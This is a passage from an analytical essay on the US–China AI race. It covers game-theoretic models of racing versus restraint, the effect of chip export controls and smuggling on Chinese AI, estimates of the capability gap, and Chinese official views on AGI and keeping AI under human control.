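Abraham and colleagues also work out where the prisoner's dilemma ends. In their model, two equal countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them reaches AGI first. The first gets a payoff A and the second a payoff B. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for dangers such as war or uncontrolled AI. Let x be the chance that a country developing at normal speed gets there first although its rival accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

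(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a coordination game, like the stag hunt, if the left side is smaller than c.

Two equal countries moving at the same speed each have a one-in-two chance of winning, so a country that accelerates alone raises its chance by 0.5 − x. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that the slower country has a one-in-four chance of winning. The left side is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. Joint restraint is stable if the shared cost is more than 2, but if it is less, each country accelerates whatever the other does.

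Governments could therefore escape the prisoner's dilemma without becoming friendlier, if they took the danger more seriously or saw second place as less terrible. Mutual restraint would then be stable, but so would a joint race. In this model both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates, so the other loses nothing by joining in.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad losing control of AI would have to be to make a pause rational. In their model, countries may differ in capability. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and one that wins after pausing has none. In one case, two countries are equally capable, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the winner gets everything. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 0. On this scale, their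 formulas imply that both countries race if losing control is worth about −1.6 or better. Between −1.6 and −8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if the other did. If it is worse than −8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

A government that expected uncontrolled AI to kill everyone might easily rate it worse than −8.9. A government that thought the 15% risk estimate was far too high would be harder to persuade. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024 and doesn't show what Trump or Xi thinks. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

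Their formulas also raise a difficulty for bargaining from a lead. The country ahead becomes readier to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but the country behind needs a stronger reason. With a very large gap, the country behind would join a pause only if losing control were worse than about −4.2, compared with −1.6 for equals. A pause in this model keeps the two countries in the same order, so the one behind would give up its best chance of overtaking. It would have little temptation to cheat, since it would probably lose either way. Still, its reluctance to pause is close to Goldstein and Salib's objection that Beijing would never sign an agreement that kept China in second place.

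Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, they think this prospect would give a rival good reason to attack the project. The sudden leap in ability needed for such an advantage would also leave very little time to learn how to control the AI, and losing control of AI that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge could use it to seize power at home, which might end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

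They conclude that each country would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, which makes the race a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If racing alone is worth 2 and restraining alone is worth 0, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also restrain is more than one in nine, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

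This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a decisive advantage but thinks the race would be fairly safe. Restraint can still fail, as another of their examples shows. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement would make restraint the better choice only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

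*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, and the same reasoning may apply to the United States and China. Pacing becomes more attractive if safety research advances faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient. Yet a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that growing shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation. In most of these models, fear of disaster makes an agreement possible but isn't enough to produce one.

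### Cutting corners on safety

Real developers can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team also has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

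Each team values building a successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly makes a team slightly more likely to win, but also makes a disaster slightly more likely if it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. When μ = 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 1/2. With five such teams, the level falls to 1/5. Halving the enmity between two teams restores full safety.

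The formulas also cover teams that know more, and give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The second row suggests that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove only part of the pressure if several developers in each country kept competing. In the last row, a higher μ makes every race safer because skill counts for more and risk-taking for less, but surprisingly, the danger still rises as the teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever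 the second team is close behind, however strong both are. With less enmity, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the third row.

### When it helps to know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker country win sometimes. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In a very decisive race between bitter enemies, they too find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is safer, because a country close behind gains less by cutting corners and one far behind may stop trying.

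Their historical examples give mixed evidence on whether better information slows a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles to their 40. Better information might have slowed this race, but probably not by much, because the Americans went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

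President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. He hurried it along after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and showed everyone that the United States was slightly behind. The first American satellite followed about four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match them. These cases illustrate the theory but are too few to test it.

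The estimates from spring 2026 put China only two to eight months behind the United States in AI. If a lead of a few months would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, it could be dangerous for the two governments to exchange detailed comparisons of who is ahead. If better AI takes years to turn into power, the same comparisons might calm both governments.

Proof that a country is keeping to a limit raises d in the worked example, but a report on how capable its AI is might set off a sprint. Inspections can easily reveal both compliance and capability. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security.

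The danger also depends on how far apart the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the country that is behind isn't very capable, that country holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by the same three found that a wider gap reduces the danger when hostility is low and increases it when hostility is high. So anyone who wants an American lead for the sake of safety also has a reason to care about relations with China.

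### What engagement could change

Engagement can make restraint more attractive by changing the payoffs. An American offer to lift chip controls as part of an agreement would make joint restraint worth more to China. A threat to cut off supplies after a breach would make racing alone worth less, and lowering that payoff from 5 to 3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The threat works only if Washington discovers the breach before China has won. China would have no such reason to hold back if the chips came without conditions, because it would keep them whether or not it raced.

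Both governments could also promise to share the benefits of AI with whichever country came second. If they believed each other, each would have less to lose by coming second. Armstrong et al. and Roussel et al. both find that this makes a dangerous race less likely.

Scientists can change how governments see the payoffs by showing that the danger of losing control of AI is real. This helps much more if both governments are convinced and each knows that the other is. If only one is convinced, it may hold back while the other keeps racing.

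Rendall and colleagues recommend joint safety research because it would make the first country to build superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. But research that makes fast development safer also weakens the reason to slow down. A pause, though, achieves more when safety research is moving quickly, which is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that faster research favours pacing. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the research is useful to a developer in a hurry.

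Meetings between leaders, or between the people who run AI programmes, might raise each country's estimate of p. That could be enough to prevent a race in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma without detection, where each country does better by racing however much it trusts the other. Even in a stag hunt, promises are weak evidence, because a country that intends to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if it doesn't, so it also has reason to promise restraint. A step that requires a sacrifice, such as the American pause that Lifland suggests, is more convincing.

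Arrangements that help each country catch the other cheating are useful in both games, provided they work quickly enough and produce few false alarms. An emergency line between the two governments could keep a false alarm from restarting the race, though it would not detect anything by itself.

Some kinds of engagement give neither country a new reason to slow down. When two governments jointly announce a policy that both already follow, as Biden and Xi did on nuclear weapons in 2024, neither gives anything up or becomes easier to check. The same is true of conferences where officials repeat known positions. Such meetings can create contacts that prove useful later, but they could also speed up the race if officials mainly use them to find out how close the other country is.

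## Whether chip controls slow Chinese AI

Most arguments about chips assume either that the controls work or that they don't. If the controls barely slow Chinese developers, they can't secure an American lead or give Washington much to bargain with, and Huang has a better case for selling chips to China. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the controls hold China back, though they seem to limit how much AI Chinese companies can run more than the quality of the best Chinese models.

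### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will together do as many calculations per second as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022. It puts Nvidia's own 2026 output at the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each can theoretically do about seven times as many calculations per second. The real gap is probably larger because Huawei's software is less mature, although the estimate leaves out China's smaller chipmakers.

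SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC. JP Morgan estimates, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a silicon wafer into a finished Ascend, Huawei's AI chip, while TSMC needs about three months for similar work. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

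For now, Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity to make the processor dies for millions of Ascend chips. But Epoch AI expects only 1.5 million finished chips in all of 2026. It expects half to use a slower kind of memory and most of the rest to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, leaving only about 240,000 with high-bandwidth memory made in China. Wccftech reported that Samsung alone had shipped 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, its output would still reach only about 11%.

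Those forecasts could be too low if Chinese memory makers expand faster than Epoch AI expects. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking 384 of them into one system, while Nvidia links 72. That helps developers train large models, but it doesn't increase the number of chips.

### Chips from elsewhere

Chinese companies also get compute by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and, since August, buying them legally.

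Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that means 750,000 to a million chips. They could provide about as much compute as all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

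Part of this estimate comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records the first country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. So when a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But those passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that a lot of them contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues value the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. The rest of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must come from earlier years, other routes or private data that outsiders can't check.

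Other investigators have followed particular chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace chips bought by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to China, on systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom (Liu, *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*). Thirty-two chips are far too few to matter to a developer, but they are more direct evidence than a mismatch in customs figures.

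Washington was slow to act on its suspicions about Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control bureau, and then held back a blacklisting for months. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing them, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission does not establish how much smuggling there is.

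Renting was probably as important as smuggling, and much of it was legal. In October ServerNews relayed a forecast that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By that forecast, they were renting more compute this year than Huawei would make. The forecast predates November's remote-access rule, and suppliers were already becoming more careful. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had given its overseas cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota and that black-market prices for racks of B300s had risen to $2.8 million.

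Since the rule came out, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants have reportedly tried to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused related loans. Existing suppliers have until mid-February to get licences, so it is too early to know how much access China will lose. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

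Legal purchases have been small by comparison. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in the quarter before it stopped shipments. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 96,000 chips, roughly a third of the number Washington had approved by May.

Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, with no more H200 sales, would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. If Trump instead let Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies, the advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027. The advantage in 2030 depends heavily on Chinese chip production.

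| American advantage in compute in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Trump makes deals on access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Small changes in the assumptions about smuggling or memory could change these scenarios a lot. The scenarios still suggest that enforcement could make a large difference within a year, but its effect by 2030 is much harder to predict.

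### How far behind Chinese models are

To express the gap in months, researchers look for the date when an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The answer depends on which American model they count from. If a Chinese model released in July is better than an American model from January but worse than one from April, its developer is six months behind counting from January and three counting from April. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and compare the lines.

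The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government and combines scores from many tests into one scale, as Epoch AI does with its capabilities index. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes a technical paper in which DeepSeek estimates its own lag. The most recent figure is from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

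| Estimate | Date | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best models since 2023 | Data to about December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek, on its own V4 | Spring 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Ahmed, on where Chinese models may be heading | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

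CAISI and DeepSeek give different ranges for the same model's lag, though the ranges are fairly close. Each has a reason to prefer its own answer, because CAISI is part of the US government, which wants its controls to look effective, and DeepSeek wants customers. For GLM-5.2, the lag in the table is the time since an American model of similar ability came out.

Other estimates of the gap are much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% in April, as The Next Web reported in *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

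A 3% gap can be consistent with a six-month lag, because the best models now get nearly everything right on many tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored between 95% and 99% on three sets of competition mathematics, about the same as the best American models. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. Developers can't train a model on the answers to a private test, so this one is probably a better measure of ability on unfamiliar work.

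Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, compares very differently with American models depending on the test. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's rankings for front-end coding, which covers the part of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American advantage. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models in hacking tests. The British and American testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models,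 though it finished the attack once in ten attempts.

Those hacking results were preliminary and covered only one kind of work. But many supporters of the controls worry most about hacking, where the United States had a clear lead in July.

### Distillation

Chinese developers may be close behind partly because they train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. A developer can distill a model without smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distill their models to build competitors, but the technique itself is common and legal.

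Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Analysts in Osmonbekov (2026), *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, also think it isn't the only explanation, and the article attributes much of the narrowing to efficiency.

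Kimi K3's results fit the idea that distillation matters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so much weaker at hacking. American companies block many hacking requests in the model versions they sell, so a developer copying those models' answers would get plenty of good website code but few working attacks. But Moonshot might instead have spent less effort on hacking, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

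If distillation accounts for most of China's recent progress, American companies could slow it by detecting and blocking distillation, and chips would matter less to the gap between American and Chinese AI. Distillation also helps a follower more than a leader. A company that learns mainly from Claude can get close to Claude with relatively little compute, but it would need other methods, and probably much more compute, to get well ahead.

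### What a small gap shows

The small gap doesn't prove that the controls have failed, though people often cite it as proof. Judging the controls would require comparing China today with a China that had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022. If that China would also have been seven months behind, the controls did nothing for the American lead, but if it would have been level or ahead, they achieved a great deal. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't include an earlier gap to compare with the current one.

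Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote much of its compute to research while his team used most of its own just to serve customers. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or excuse a weak model. Buyers paying black-market prices for B300s have no such motive, and they evidently want more chips than they can get legally.

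Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's chip shortage to a lack of capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought more chips, but probably not as many as their American rivals. However, the controls may have deterred some investors, because the chips weren't for sale.

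American developers have much more compute than Chinese ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Researchers need chips to try out ideas as well as to train the final model, so the controls have probably slowed the best Chinese models by some months, though nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

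### Building a model and running it

A chip shortage limits a country's ability to run AI widely more than its ability to train one very good model. Epoch AI estimates that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which a determined company or government could gather even in a country that had few. Once the model is trained, each additional customer or automated worker adds to the compute needed to run it. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips might therefore train an equally good model but run far fewer copies.

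Huawei has designed its latest chips around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. When a model answers a question, it first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the reply one piece at a time, which requires faster memory. The 750,000 chips that will use slower memory in 2026 are for the reading stage, and Huawei is saving its high-bandwidth memory for other chips.

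Patel made this point to Huang about automated hackers. It also applies to police sorting through intercepted messages, who could use a slightly older model but would need more chips to watch more people. The controls could therefore be useful even if Chinese models caught up completely.

But chip controls do little to stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. Because most of these models are open-weight, a company in Brazil or Indonesia can run Alibaba's Qwen for its own customers on American chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's strength in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform. The November rule doesn't apply to this kind of use because it covers compute that goes to Chinese companies.

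Building AI models may also be coming to depend more on the capacity to run them. American developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, so the number of copies they can run affects how soon they finish the next model. The CFR article suggested in the spring that this might already be widening the gap between American and Chinese AI. If AI comes to do most of the research, a chip shortage that now mainly limits Chinese companies' ability to serve customers would also limit how good their best models are.

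### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Beijing wanted to replace American chips long before 2022, though Huang blames the controls for its efforts to do so. The Lexington Institute's *Race For The Future*, a paper advocating American technological leadership, traces China's plan to overtake the United States to 2015. The Chinese government set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014.

Chinese companies were less enthusiastic than their government about switching to domestic chips. They bought from Nvidia because its chips were better, and until 2022 they had little reason to adapt their software to Huawei's. The US controls gave them a reason by making the supply of American chips unreliable. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says the company's market share in China has fallen to zero, and Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Without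 the controls, some of that money would probably have gone to Nvidia.

Beijing held up deliveries of the H200 for months instead of welcoming the chip. This suggests that China's effort to replace American chips with domestic ones isn't only a response to American restrictions, and that lifting the controls wouldn't reverse it.

The controls have increased demand for Huawei's chips while making them harder to produce. So far the second effect looks larger, since Huawei could sell more chips if it had the memory and equipment to make them. That could change in the 2030s, because Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in 2030, which would let it fit more transistors on a chip without the machines it can't buy.

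China has also retaliated by restricting exports of materials that other countries need. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new limits on chipmaking equipment and memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, motors and weapons. After Trump met Xi, it suspended the expansion for a year. By then the two governments were also fighting over tariffs and blacklists, so it isn't clear how much of this was a response to the chip controls. Still, Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to be one reason Washington will neither fully enforce its controls nor give them up.

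### Does a small gap make the race fiercer?

Game theory gives reasons to worry about both a small gap between rivals and a large one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader takes more risks when a rival is close behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that is far behind is more reluctant to agree to a pause, because a pause would keep it behind.

American reactions in 2026 mostly fit the first worry. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances increased the pressure on American companies and left Washington unsure what to do next. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as continuing to race while voicing concern about the dangers. Many American supporters of tighter controls now say that the United States can risk slowing down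 only if China does too, a view that becomes harder to dispute as the gap narrows.

Yet some of the strongest American calls for restraint also came when the gap was small. The employees' statement about pacing appeared 12 days after Kimi K3, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. These people seem to have been influenced more by alarm about what their own models could do than by the gap with Moonshot or DeepSeek.

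A larger gap would relieve some pressure on American companies and increase it on Chinese ones. The gap might also tempt Americans who think a lead could be decisive to use theirs before it disappears. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement and fast-growing Chinese production, the American advantage in compute falls from 12 times in 2027 to 5 times in 2030. Those three years could be a good time to slow down and negotiate, but American leaders might see them as their last chance to win, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to expect them to think so.

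## Whether the two countries are racing for the same thing

American supporters of chip controls usually assume that China wants to reach superintelligence first. If they are wrong, Beijing might give up less by agreeing to a limit than they think. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that sees little difference between first and second place has little reason to speed up. But it also needs a reason to hold back, and a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence may not fear it.

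### What Beijing plans for

China's broadest AI strategy, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through the economy, most urgently to support growth and cope with an ageing population. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) notes that the plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed whole economies without making one country the permanent winner. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

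Control matters as much as growth to China's leaders. Chinese officials want AI used throughout the economy in ways they can monitor and steer, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from keeping the Party in charge. That priority gives the Party its own reasons to be wary of AI that nobody can control.

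In The Wire China in September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the best-known case that China isn't racing. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it. They also wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

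The evidence has become more mixed since then. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Transformer considers this cautious and notes that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* replies that reading the term that way was safe in 2017, but that the new plan distinguishes it from general-purpose large models. ChinaTalk seems to be right about the wording, but a promise to explore does not commit China to a budget or a date.

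Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* bases part of its case on a 2018 speech in which Xi called AI a strategic resource for "leapfrog development". The article takes this to presuppose AGI ambitions, although Xi didn't use the term. That is a lot to infer from language that would suit almost any important technology.

The Chinese government's actions are better evidence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI, so money is available. But Transformer found no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's compute, which it considers necessary for a serious state programme to build AGI.

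### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese executives sound much more like their American rivals. According to *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up*, Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, told a developer conference in September 2025 that AGI would lead to superintelligence, which could produce "super scientists". The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have also said they want to build AGI. Tencent's chief AI scientist, who used to work at OpenAI, wants to build it too. *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) treats that appointment at Tencent as a sign that Chinese companies are changing direction.

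Chinese AI companies have also begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

Chinese AI companies' spending falls far short of their ambitions. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that shortages and government priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete instead by making models cheaper to run, getting more people to use them and putting them into robots. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for companies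 with so few chips and so little capital.

Low spending is weak evidence about what Chinese companies want, because they may be doing only what they can afford. If they had ten times as many chips, some of them might behave like OpenAI.

Other Chinese experts expect AGI to take longer. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, once predicted that it would take until at least 2034. Andrew Yao, one of the IDAIS scientists, thinks that true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

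Chinese AI companies seem to have started believing in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, according to the LessWrong post. If so, this could either help or hinder restraint. An executive who expects AI to become only as good as an excellent engineer has little reason to gamble on finishing first, but also little reason to accept a pause, because they would not expect such an AI to take over the world. Greater belief in superintelligence would increase both the perceived value of winning and the fear of losing control.

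A country can also reach superintelligence without trying to be first. Chinese developers are perhaps six months behind American companies, and if they keep copying whatever those companies build, they will reach it soon after them.

### "Always under human control"

Xi Jinping gave his fullest public account of AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the speech, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to ensure "that AI is always under human control", and for constant improvements to the measures that "forestall loss of control".

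Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically as a danger of AI. In January, he had raised loss of control as a danger of future technologies in general, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. The January remark is some evidence of real concern, because he was speaking mainly to Chinese officials, and outsiders see only summaries of such sessions.

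In mid-November an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that the article didn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

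Xi's words could also serve China's interests. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told DigiChina that Chinese officials treated the safety of underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged behind. Now that those models are close to the best, China has more reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their worries. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in the speech, which is China's usual complaint about American export controls. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

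The timing doesn't show whether officials are acting out of worry about dangerous models or a wish to look responsible abroad. Both motives would grow stronger once their own companies were close to building such models.

It is also somewhat unclear what Xi wants to control. Arcesati notes that "controllable" has been a favourite word in Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. American and Chinese leaders could therefore both promise to keep AI under human control and mean quite different things.

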